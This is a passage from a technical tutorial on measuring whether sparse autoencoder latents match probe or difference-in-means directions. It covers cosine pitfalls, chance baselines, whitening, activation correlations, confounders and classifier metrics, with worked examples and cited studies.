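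The angle between a latent's encoder and decoder limits how much a reference's cosine with one can differ from its cosine with the other. Suppose a reference has a cosine of 0.90 with the decoder. If the encoder and decoder have a cosine of 0.94 with each other, the reference must have a cosine of at least 0.70 with the encoder. If they have a cosine of 0.59, the reference's cosine with the encoder could be as low as 0.18. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) shows that choosing the encoder or the decoder can also change which latent matches best. It matches latents from Gemma Scope, Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2, with latents from another SAE, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most latents with a close match by one measure also had a close match by the other, but a smaller group matched different latents.

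The sign of the cosine matters because a latent's activation can't go below zero. A latent whose encoder has a cosine of $-0.9$ with a refusal direction fires when the model's activation moves away from refusal, so it would be a poor refusal detector. A search by absolute cosine could still select it.

This problem affects many latents in real SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Many came in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents with nearly opposite encoders and nearly opposite decoders, each covering half of the same axis. For each latent, Sun and colleagues multiplied its encoder cosine with every other latent by the corresponding decoder cosine and took the highest product. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.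 A reference direction along such an axis might have a cosine of 0.95 with one member of the pair and $-0.96$ with the other. A search by absolute value would then pick the latent that fires on the wrong side. It is safer to report the most positive and most negative matches separately.

### The chance level

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* derives. Gemma 2 2B has $d = 2{,}304$, so the standard deviation is $1/48$, or about 0.021. But the candidate is usually the best match among thousands of latents, so its cosine should be compared with the highest cosine among thousands of random directions.

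The probability that one random cosine exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions, we therefore expect roughly one above the level at which $N e^{-dt^2/2} = 1$, which gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}.$$

For $N = 16{,}384$ latents and $d = 2{,}304$, the estimated maximum cosine similarity by chance is 0.09, slightly above the average maximum, which is closer to 0.083. A dictionary 64 times as large would raise the estimate only to 0.11. Dimension matters more. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, the best of 16,384 random directions reaches about 0.16.

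By this standard almost any reported match is far above chance. The standard is too lenient, because the activations of language models vary much more along some directions than along others, and both latents and reference directions tend to follow that variation. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal axis, we can summarise the unevenness as an effective number of dimensions:

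$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

Two directions drawn at random from the distribution of the activations typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions. If $d_{\text{eff}}$ were 50 rather than the full 2,304, the highest cosine between a probe and 16,384 such directions would be about 0.6 instead of 0.09.

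This correction is itself rough, so it is better to measure the chance level on the actual data. One way is to shuffle the labels:

1. Reassign the positive and negative labels at random. If the examples come in pairs, swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs.
2. Recompute the reference direction with the same recipe.
3. Repeat the whole search for the best latent and record its cosine.
4. Do this 999 times and count how often the shuffled result is at least as high as the real one.

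If the count is $k$, the probability of a match this good by chance is about $(k+1)/1000$. The third step is essential because recomputing the direction but keeping the original latent tests only one latent, while the real search covered thousands.

Shuffling the labels removes every difference between the two classes, not just the concept. In the invented reviews, a latent for exclamation marks would easily exceed the cosines obtained with shuffled labels. For a second null, we therefore compute reference directions for several dozen unrelated concepts, using the same recipe, number of examples and style of prompt, and take the candidate latent's cosine with each. The latent should stay fixed here, because an unrelated concept may well have its own good latent, which a new search would find.

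Data from Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, show why this second null is necessary. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and computed a difference-in-means direction for each from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. For each direction, Bal then found the closest decoder direction by absolute cosine in a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Latent 14149 was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines of both signs and absolute values from 0.30 to 0.70. Three other latents were the closest matches for five, five and four concepts, so four latents accounted for 22 of the 83 best matches.

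For GPT-2 small, the formula for random directions gives a cosine below 0.2 even with a million latents. A researcher who tested only the concept with the 0.70 match would have compared 0.70 with 0.2 and reported a clear success. Comparing 0.70 with the same latent's other cosines would have raised doubts.

Bal does not establish what causes these collisions. Noise may contribute, because a direction computed from sixteen prompts contains a lot of noise, mostly along the axes where activations vary most. A latent lying along such an axis would match many noisy directions, with either sign. Shared wording also contributes. When Bal added concepts whose prompts came from a single template with the country names swapped, even more concepts collided on the same latents.

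The baseline cosine from comparable latents can also be high. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each latent's decoder with the embedding of the token that activates it most. Latents that respond to a single token had a mean cosine of 0.674, but latents with several meanings averaged 0.392. A cosine of 0.4 with a token's embedding is therefore ordinary even for a latent that isn't specific to that token.

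### What a middling cosine permits

Beating the chance level shows that a latent and a reference are related. It does not show that they are the same direction. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, we can write the reference as

$$u = c\, d_i + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\; n,$$

where $n$ is a unit vector at right angles to the decoder direction. The latent's direction accounts for $c^2$ of the reference's squared length. At a cosine of 0.5 that is a quarter, and the other three quarters lie in directions to which the latent contributes nothing. In 2,304 dimensions, 0.5 is also 24 standard deviations above the average for random directions, so a match can be overwhelmingly significant and mostly wrong.

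Two latents that each have a moderate cosine with the reference may not be similar to each other. If each has cosine $c = \cos\theta$ with the reference, the angle between them can be as large as $2\theta$, so their cosine with each other can be as low as $\cos 2\theta = 2c^2 - 1$.

| Cosine with the reference | Angle | Share of squared length | Lowest possible cosine between two latents with this score |
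|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 73° | 9% | −0.82 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 25% | −0.50 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 64% | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 81% | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% | 0.96 |

Two latents can each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same reference direction and still be at right angles to each other. In the invented reviews, the mean difference $(1, 1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with both the warmth direction and the exclamation-mark direction, which are at right angles. If two research groups each found a latent with a cosine of 0.7 to the same truth direction, they would not have shown that they found the same thing. At a cosine of 0.5, four latents can match the reference equally well and all be at right angles to one another.

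Some published alignments are lower still. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) propose an SAE whose decoder has extra terms for pairs and triples of latents that fire together. They tested it in GPT-2 small on 27 compound concepts, such as Starbucks, which they paired with latents for "star" and "coffee". For each concept, they added the two latents' decoder directions and compared the sum with a difference-in-means direction computed from 20 sentences with the concept and 20 without. The mean cosine was 0.372 for PolySAE and 0.311 for an ordinary SAE.

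Koromilas and colleagues present this as better alignment. PolySAE does align better on average, but the two SAEs tied on 14 of the 27 concepts. The PolySAE directions account for about 14% of the squared length of a typical reference. These figures are for sums of two latents. If the two decoder directions have equal length and are roughly at right angles, the average cosine for a single latent is only about 0.26 for PolySAE and 0.22 for the ordinary SAE. Noise in references computed from 40 sentences will have lowered all of these numbers, so the right comparison is with the ceiling that split halves of the data would give.

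The PolySAE directions were useful for steering despite their low alignment. Koromilas and colleagues added them to the model's activations on 324 combinations of prompt and concept. Compared with no steering, the intended word moved up the ranking of likely next tokens in 230 cases and down in only three. Two directions with a cosine of 0.37 are not the same, but both may still push the model towards the same word.

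### Centring, whitening and the causal inner product

The numbers so far use the ordinary inner product, which treats all coordinates alike. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain why a model's training does not favor this inner product over others. A language model predicts the next word from the inner products $\lambda \cdot \gamma$, where $\lambda$ is its final activation and $\gamma$ is the unembedding vector it stores for each word in its vocabulary. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the unembedding vectors by its inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$, these inner products stay the same, and so do all the predictions, but the cosine between two activations generally changes.

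It still makes sense to start with the ordinary cosine when one of the vectors comes from an SAE, because the SAE's training loss includes the squared length of the reconstruction error. Yao and colleagues note that rotations and reflections are the only changes of coordinates that preserve this length for every possible error. So the SAE depends on the ordinary geometry, even if the language model doesn't. This argument helps less for SAEs trained on the query and key vectors inside attention layers. In standard attention, many changes to the model's weights would alter the angles without changing any output, so a cosine describes one particular set of weights and not the function that the model computes.

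**Centring** means subtracting the mean activation first. It doesn't change a difference in means, because the mean cancels, or a probe trained with an unpenalised constant term. But it has a large effect on a reference that is itself an average activation. Suppose all activations share a component of length 3, and two concepts add components of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other. The average activations for the two concepts have a cosine of $9/10$, which falls to 0 once the shared component is subtracted. Comparing a latent with the uncentred mean activation on positive examples therefore mostly measures the shared component.

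**Whitening** rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. For two displacements, such as a difference in means $\delta$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, the cosine becomes

$$\frac{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1} d_i}{\sqrt{(\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta)\,(d_i \cdot \Sigma^{-1} d_i)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Take two coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the displacements $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their ordinary cosine is 0.98. Whitening turns them into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles. It can also reverse a sign: $(5, 1)$ and $(-5, 1)$ have an ordinary cosine of $-0.92$ and a whitened one of 0.6. For two readouts, the corresponding matrix is $\Sigma$ itself, and the result is the correlation between their scores over the text used to estimate $\Sigma$.

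Whitening can reveal a difference that a few high-variance axes had hidden. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) suggests that whitening helps with sentence embeddings because it amplifies low-variance directions, where concepts tend to lie. But it also amplifies the noise in those directions. Suppose we compute a difference in means from 100 examples per class in 2,304 dimensions, and the classes are far enough apart for an ideal classifier to reach 98% accuracy. After whitening, the true difference has a squared length of 16, while the noise has an average squared length of $2{,}304 \times (1/100 + 1/100) \approx 46$. Even a latent that matched the true difference exactly would have an expected cosine of only about $\sqrt{16/62} \approx 0.51$ with our estimate. We therefore have to remeasure the reliability of the reference and the chance level with the whitened inner product.

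**The causal inner product** of Park and colleagues starts from a requirement about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if we can vary either one freely while holding the other fixed, as with the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. Park and colleagues look for an inner product that makes the directions of all such pairs orthogonal. Under the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words of the vocabulary, they derive a family of candidates and use the simplest,

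$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma'.$$

They acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this member of the family to the others.

The formula applies to directions in the space of unembedding vectors, which act as readouts. For displacements in activation space, the same geometry requires $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ without the inverse, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses that version to set the lengths of activation differences. It is easy to get this wrong. Writing $C$ for $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, the correct cosine between a probe $w$ and a decoder direction $d_i$ is

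$$\frac{w \cdot d_i}{\sqrt{w^\top C^{-1} w}\,\sqrt{d_i^\top C\, d_i}}.$$

Unlike the ordinary cosine between a probe and a decoder direction, this measure stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, as long as $C$ is transformed to match.

Park and colleagues tested their choice of inner product on 27 concepts, mostly grammatical forms and pairs of languages. In LLaMA-2-7B, most separable concepts were close to orthogonal under both the ordinary and the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, this held only under the causal one. The ordinary cosine can therefore be reasonable in one model and misleading in another. But these tests, like the proof, cover only the last layer.

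Researchers also dispute how much this orthogonality shows. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies Park and colleagues' whitening to made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". These were also nearly orthogonal, as were categories computed from random, untrained unembedding vectors. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Whitening itself partly explains these results. In a space with at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words, it can make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever they mean, and in smaller spaces it can come close.

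This objection weakens the inference from a low causal cosine to "these concepts are unrelated", but it doesn't account for a high one, since whitening does not tend to align unrelated vectors. For a claimed match, it makes sense to report the ordinary cosine first, then the whitened or causal cosine with the matrix that defines it. If the match holds under only one of these inner products, the report should say which.

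### Near-perfect cosines with latents that never fire

High cosines have their own problem, which Bal studied in July 2026 with a toy model whose true directions are known. Its input is a list of 32 features. Each is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list $x$ into eight numbers and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b).$$

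Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Bal gave later features less weight in the training loss, and the model dropped the ten least important ones and represented the other 22.

Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on $h$. These SAEs keep only the $k$ highest encoder scores for each input, instead of applying a fixed threshold, and set any negative ones to zero. One SAE used $k = 4$ and reconstructed the features well. The other used $k = 13$, far too many for inputs that contain 1.6 features on average, and Bal treated it as a deliberately degraded example. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine with the feature's direction and counted 0.90 or more as a match. Bal then presented the feature alone in 500 inputs to see whether the latent ever fired. Bal calls a latent that never fires on these inputs causally inert,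 because ablating it can't change anything.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results exactly repeatable on one machine.

| | Well-trained SAE ($k = 4$) | Degraded SAE ($k = 13$) |
|---|---|---|
| First run: best matches that never fired | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: matches at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: those that never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Size of the cosines for those that never fired | 0.9997 and 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994 and 0.9995 |

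The figure of 17 in 22, or 77%, is a share of all best matches, although the abstract describes it as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, at 0.92. With these settings, only about 11% of the features passed on average over three training runs, which is no better than chance in eight dimensions. The best of 128 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.83, and it exceeds 0.90 about 11% of the time. The second run is a better guide to how often a match above the threshold is inert, with 3 cases in 18 for the degraded SAE and 2 in 22 for the good one.

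All five of these cases have the same cause. The toy model can store two features on one axis, as an antipodal pair with $W_i \approx -W_j$, because the features are rarely present together and negative outputs are cut off at zero. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of $-0.9998$. When feature 1 is present, $h$ moves along $W_1$, which raises the output for feature 1 and makes the output for feature 8 negative before the cutoff sets it to zero.

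The good SAE learned a single latent for this axis, number 78, pointing along $W_1$. It fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, which pushes its encoder score below zero. But its cosine with $W_8$ is $-0.9997$, which looks like a near-perfect match after taking the absolute value. Better training makes the problem worse in one respect, because a more accurate latent has an absolute cosine even closer to 1 with the feature it misses. A search that kept the sign would have rejected latent 78 as a match for feature 8, along with the other four.

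Antipodal latents can still be used for steering. Bal set latent 78 to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, and feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Across the five antipodal cases, this ratio ranged from 143 to 310, among the highest in the study. A decoder direction can therefore work very well for adding a feature even when its latent is useless for detecting that feature. Successful steering with the sign reversed does not show that the latent represents the concept.

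The sign does not explain every failure. In the first run, most of the 17 latents did not fire because other latents had higher encoder scores and took all 13 places. This can happen even when the cosine is high and positive, because the decoder direction does not affect which latents fire. When Bal ran the code on Windows, one latent in the degraded SAE, with a cosine of 0.924, passed as a match but never fired. This did not happen on Linux, because the latent was so close to the cutoff that the result differed between the two systems. Running the positive examples through the SAE once and recording how often the candidate fires would reveal both kinds of failure.

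On GPT-2 small, Bal lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.5 because a difference in means from sixteen prompts is a much weaker reference than a known direction. Only 7 of the 83 concepts passed, and one of the seven latents (14%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 58%) never fired on its concept. The low number of passes is hard to interpret, because noisy references would produce it even if good latents existed.

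The toy results are limited because they come from eight dimensions, one training run per SAE in the second test, and features presented one at a time, which never happens in ordinary text. Real SAEs may also handle opposed features differently. The dense pairs that Sun and colleagues found have a separate latent for each side of the axis, so a signed search would have a correct latent to find. Bal does not expect the toy rates to carry over to real models. The counterexample still applies, because the encoder and decoder are separate in real SAEs too. A latent can have a cosine of 0.9997 in absolute value with the concept's direction and never fire on the concept.

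## Compare their activations over text

Two latents can share a decoder direction but never fire on the same token, for example if one fires on a concept in English and the other fires on that concept in French. Others can fire on exactly the same tokens even though their decoder directions are at right angles. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that both extremes are possible even when an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. We therefore have to run text through the model to find out whether a latent and a reference direction respond to the same text.

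### Correlating a latent with a projection

For each token $t$, we record the latent's activation $f_t$ and the projection of the model's activation on the reference direction, $p_t = u \cdot h_t$. The Pearson correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}.$$

The length of $u$ and any constant in the probe don't affect the comparison. If the labels describe whole texts instead of tokens, we first have to reduce the activations on each text to one number. *CorrSteer* (2025), a method that picks latents for steering by their correlation with correct answers, uses the latent's maximum activation over the generated tokens.

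A difference in means is the displacement between the class means, so projecting activations on it includes noise that a probe would cancel. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a gap of 6 between the classes, this projection correlates at only 0.77 with the best probe's score, although both represent the same concept. A latent that detects the concept as well as the probe would therefore look like a mediocre match for the difference in means.

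We can compare the probe with the latent's value before the threshold, $z_t = e_i \cdot h_t + c_i$, or with its activation after the threshold. Before the threshold, the correlation is the covariance-weighted cosine from the previous section. It depends on the text only through the covariance, but the covariance can matter a great deal. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would separate the classes in another from its similarity to a probe trained on the second dataset. Similarity weighted by the second dataset's covariance explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in all eight conditions they tested, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. They did not test latents, but a latent's value before the threshold is also a linear readout, so its correlation with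 a probe can change with the text in the same way.

A latent's activation after the threshold depends on the threshold as well as the encoder direction. Latent A in the invented model has an encoder exactly along the reference direction, so its correlation with the projection is 1 before the threshold. After the threshold, the correlation falls to 0.52 because the latent is zero on nine inputs in ten. Reporting both correlations shows whether a low value after the threshold comes from a wrong direction or from a threshold that is too high.

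### Why a sparse signal cannot fully match a dense one

A projection takes a different value on almost every token, while most latents are at zero nearly all the time. Suppose the projection has a standard normal distribution and the latent has the same direction, so that $f = p$ when $p > \theta$ and $f = 0$ otherwise. Let $\phi$ be the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The mean of $f$ is $\phi(\theta)$, and the means of $f^2$ and $fp$ are both $m = \theta\phi(\theta) + 1 - \Phi(\theta)$, which gives

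$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m - \phi(\theta)^2}}.$$

If the latent fires on half of all tokens, $r$ is 0.86. It falls to 0.60 at a firing rate of 10%, 0.27 at 1% and 0.11 at 0.1%. The latent has exactly the right direction in every case, but its activation stays at zero on tokens where it doesn't fire, while the projection still varies.

Even a perfect detector of a yes-or-no concept has this problem. Suppose the concept is present in a share $q$ of tokens, and the projection has a standard deviation of 1 in each group but is higher by $a$ when the concept is present. A latent that fires with activation 1 on exactly those tokens has the correlation

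$$r = \frac{a\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 q(1-q)}}.$$

With $a = 5$, the two groups barely overlap, but the correlation between the latent and the direction is only 0.45 if 1% of tokens have the concept, as might be the case in ordinary text. The same latent and direction have a correlation of 0.93 in a labelled dataset where half the examples have the concept. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the share of tokens with the concept.

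Changing the topic of the text may matter less. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different random seeds, measuring their overall mismatch by how latents fire together. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, the mismatch was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. Three larger models, with ten seeds each, showed no clear difference.

We can make the comparison fairer by giving both signals the same firing rate. If the latent fires on 1% of tokens, we set the projection to zero outside its own top 1% and then compute the correlation. In the normal example, this raises the correlation from 0.27 to 1. The original correlation is still worth reporting, next to the highest value a latent with that firing rate could reach.

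### A correlation of 0.71 with half the cases missed

Comparing a latent with the true label instead of the projection avoids the problem of a dense signal, but it can still make the match look better than it is. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 tokens, and the latent fires on 50 of these and nowhere else.

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 50 | 50 |
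| Concept absent | 0 | 9,900 |

If we code both the label and the latent as 0 or 1, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{50 \times 9{,}900 - 50 \times 0}{\sqrt{100 \times 9{,}900 \times 50 \times 9{,}950}} \approx 0.71.$$

The latent misses half the cases, even though its accuracy is 99.5% and many readers would consider its score of 0.71 a good match. Suvorikova and colleagues proved a general rule for a latent that matches a broader signal on part of that signal's range and is inactive elsewhere. Their similarity measure, which is nearly the same as the Pearson correlation when the concept is rare, equals the square root of the share of the signal that the latent covers. A latent that covers a quarter of the cases scores 0.5, and a latent has to cover 81% of them to score 0.9.

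That share is measured in squared activation, not tokens. If the latent covers half the cases where the broader signal is active, and the signal is three times as strong on that half as on the other, the share is 90% and the similarity is 0.95, even though the latent misses half the cases.

A latent that makes the opposite error, firing on all 100 tokens with the concept and on 100 others, has almost the same correlation, 0.70. Reporting all four counts, as in the table, shows which kind of error a latent makes.

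Real latents have similar gaps. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and compared four latents with simple rules for recognising a kind of text. Over about 40 million tokens, a latent for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.74 with its rule. In their random examples, it did not fire on the prefix "al-" five times, and each time another Arabic-script latent fired instead.

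A low correlation can also come from errors in the reference. A latent for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with its rule, but the latent was right in nearly all the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues inspected. For example, the rule missed sequences containing spaces. The correlation for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, was only 0.38, which they attribute mostly to an overly broad rule that also matched hexadecimal strings. It helps to read some of the tokens on which the two signals disagree before deciding which one is wrong.

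### Which tokens to count, and how

Restricting the comparison to tokens where the latent fires hides the cases the latent misses. Under this restriction, latent A's correlation with the reference rises from 0.52 to 1. In the 10,000-token example, the correlation becomes undefined because the concept is present on every remaining token. Bricken and colleagues used a restricted measure to look for feature splitting. They computed the cosine between two latents' activations on the tokens where the first fires, then on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. This measure would give the latent and the label in the 10,000-token example a score of 1. It is useful for finding a latent that fires on only part of a broad concept, but it can't show that the latent and the concept are the same.

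Keeping only tokens where the latent fires and the probe's score is high causes a related problem, because the selection would account for part of the correlation. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models and measured how well each latent's activations correlated between models. An older method had higher correlations when the firing latents were selected jointly for all the models, but SharedSAE had higher correlations when they were selected separately for each model. Joint selection forces latents to fire together, which accounts for part of the correlation.

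Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it does not require a linear relationship and limits the influence of extreme values. But a latent that fires on 1% of tokens has 99% of its values tied at zero. In the normal example, the rank correlation is 0.17, even lower than the Pearson correlation of 0.27, because the largest projections no longer count for more. *PhysSAE* (2026), which matches latents to physical quantities in networks that solve physics equations, uses Pearson because shifts and rescalings don't affect it, and reports that Spearman leads to qualitatively identical results. Its reference quantities have a value at every grid point, so the two measures may not agree as well for a rare concept in text. For a latent and a probe, Pearson is a reasonable main measure, and a large gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations is a reason to look at a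 scatter plot.

The sample also has to contain enough tokens on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 will fire only about ten times in a million tokens. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried to predict which latents would steer well from their average correlation with other latents on a small, task-specific collection of text. It concludes that the measure is unreliable without a larger or better-targeted collection. Tokens from the same document tend to be alike, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole documents. In simulations by Suvorikova and colleagues, 95% intervals computed this way contained the true value about 95% of the time, but much less often when a few rare documents had a large effect on the result, which is likely for a rare concept.

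### Different concepts that occur together

A high correlation can also come from two different concepts that happen to occur together in the sample. Latent C responds only to exclamation marks. Its correlation with the warmth direction is exactly 1 on the invented reviews but 0 in ordinary text.

**Minimal pairs** are pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "The service was excellent" and "The service was dreadful". We subtract the latent's activation on one text from its activation on the other, do the same for the projection, and compare the two differences. The subtraction cancels anything the texts share. We also need control pairs, in which the edit changes something other than the concept, because otherwise a latent that reacts to any change of adjective would pass. Controls are also needed because an edit that looks minimal to us may greatly change which latents are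 active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the resulting changes in the set of active latents did not mirror the changes a human reader would see.

**Data where the concepts are uncorrelated** can be natural or written for the purpose. In the review example, we would collect equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, half of each with exclamation marks. Latent C's correlation with warmth would then fall to 0, while a real warmth latent would keep most of its correlation.

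If a reference direction was computed from confounded examples, testing it on clean data does not fix it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how often pairs such as positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training data. It then correlated probe scores and the best-matching latents with the true labels. The probes were stable until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5, then got worse. One kind of SAE, trained on differences between pairs of activations, stayed stable even when the two concepts always occurred together. These results come from artificial sentences and two fairly small models, so 0.5 is not a safe limit for other data.

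**Partial correlation** removes the part of the agreement that a measured third variable can explain. For a latent $f$, a projection $p$ and a confounder $c$, it is

$$r_{fp\cdot c} = \frac{r_{fp} - r_{fc}\,r_{pc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{fc}^2)(1 - r_{pc}^2)}}.$$

Suppose we test a latent against a politeness direction, but the latent tracks formality. If the latent's correlation with formality is 0.9, and formality's correlation with the politeness projection is 0.8, formality alone gives the latent and the projection a correlation of 0.72. Their partial correlation, controlling for formality, is then 0. Age had a similar effect in *GeoSAE* (2026), which examines latents from a model of brain scans. Without a correction for age, nearly every latent appeared to be related to Alzheimer's disease.

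The correction is incomplete if we measure the confounder inaccurately. If our formality ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with true formality, the partial correlation in the example would be 0.49 instead of 0, and we might report a politeness latent that does not exist. Controlling for too much causes the opposite error. Counts of words like "excellent" are part of how text expresses sentiment, so removing their effect would also remove part of a real match.

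Sample size is another limit. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tested several methods on simulated data in which only 15 of 100 concepts influenced a network. Methods that looked at one concept at a time scored irrelevant concepts higher the more strongly they were correlated with relevant ones. Partial $R^2$, a measure related to the squared partial correlation, avoided this but needed about 5,000 samples to match the accuracy of the paper's own method. When the confounder and the concept always occur together, as in the invented reviews, the formula gives $0/0$, and separating the two requires new data.

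### What matching latents with latents can teach

Activation correlation is an established way to compare dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random seeds and an SAE on each. For every latent in the first SAE, they found the latent in the second with the highest Pearson correlation over 40,960,000 tokens. The median of these correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way. *Towards Universality* (2024) applied the method to two architectures, Pythia and Mamba, using a million tokens of web text and 24,576 latents per layer. Choosing the best match from so many latents inflates the correlation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, so this search needs the same shuffled-label test as the search by cosine.

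Computing these correlations takes a lot of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found that the cosine could stand in for them in one setting, a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity (R² = 0.87).

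This may not hold for a latent and a probe. Both of Leask and colleagues' latents are inactive on most tokens, so their activations can match almost perfectly, whereas a probe's score varies on every token. Both SAEs were also trained to reconstruct the same layer on the same text, so latents with similar decoders probably have similar encoders and thresholds too. A probe has no threshold, and its weights depend on the noise in its labelled examples.

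The figure of 0.87 covers only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, and the best match for a supervised direction can have a lower cosine. Even a latent whose absolute cosine with a feature is near 1 may never fire on it, as Bal found in a toy model. Anyone who wants to use the cosine as a shortcut for probes can check whether both measures agree on a few dozen concepts.

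## Compare them as classifiers

Many claims that a latent matches a probe rest on the fact that both classify the same labelled examples about equally well. The strength of this evidence depends on the score used, the threshold set for the latent, and what else differs between the labelled groups.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Take the latent from the 10,000-token example, which fires on 50 of the 100 tokens that have the concept and on no others. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but a latent that never fires would reach 99.0%. Other scores are more informative:

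- **Precision** is the share of firings that are correct, here $50/50 = 1$.
- **Recall** is the share of concept tokens on which the latent fires, here $50/100 = 0.5$.
- **F1** combines the two: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Here it is 0.67.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of other tokens on which the latent stays silent, here $(50\% + 100\%)/2 = 75\%$.
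- **AUROC** is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5.

If a latent's activation takes only two values, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. We can compare three such latents on the same tokens.

| Latent | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 50 of the 100 concept tokens | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
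| Fires on all 100 and on 100 others | 99.0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Never fires | 99.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

F1 gives the same score to a latent that misses half the cases and to one that is wrong half the times it fires. AUROC gives them different scores, but the second latent scores 0.995 even though half its firings are false.

F1 also depends on how common the concept is. The F1 of the latent with 100 false firings rises from 0.67 to about 0.995 on a dataset where half the examples have the concept, because there are far fewer tokens without the concept on which it can misfire. A latent that fires on everything would score 0.67 on that dataset. F1 should therefore be reported with the share of positive examples, precision, and recall.

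### Where to set the threshold

The simplest rule is to count the concept as present whenever the latent fires. But SAE training sets a latent's threshold to help reconstruction, so another cut-off may classify the examples better. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried ten cut-offs for latents in models of chess and Othello, from zero to 90% of the latent's maximum activation. The best was usually zero, 10% or 20%. Another option is to learn the cut-off from the labels by fitting a logistic regression to the latent's activation.

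We can also apply the cut-off to the encoder's score before the latent's own threshold is applied. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) did this for its main results because it gave more usable latents. However, this tests only the encoder direction, so a latent could score well without ever firing.

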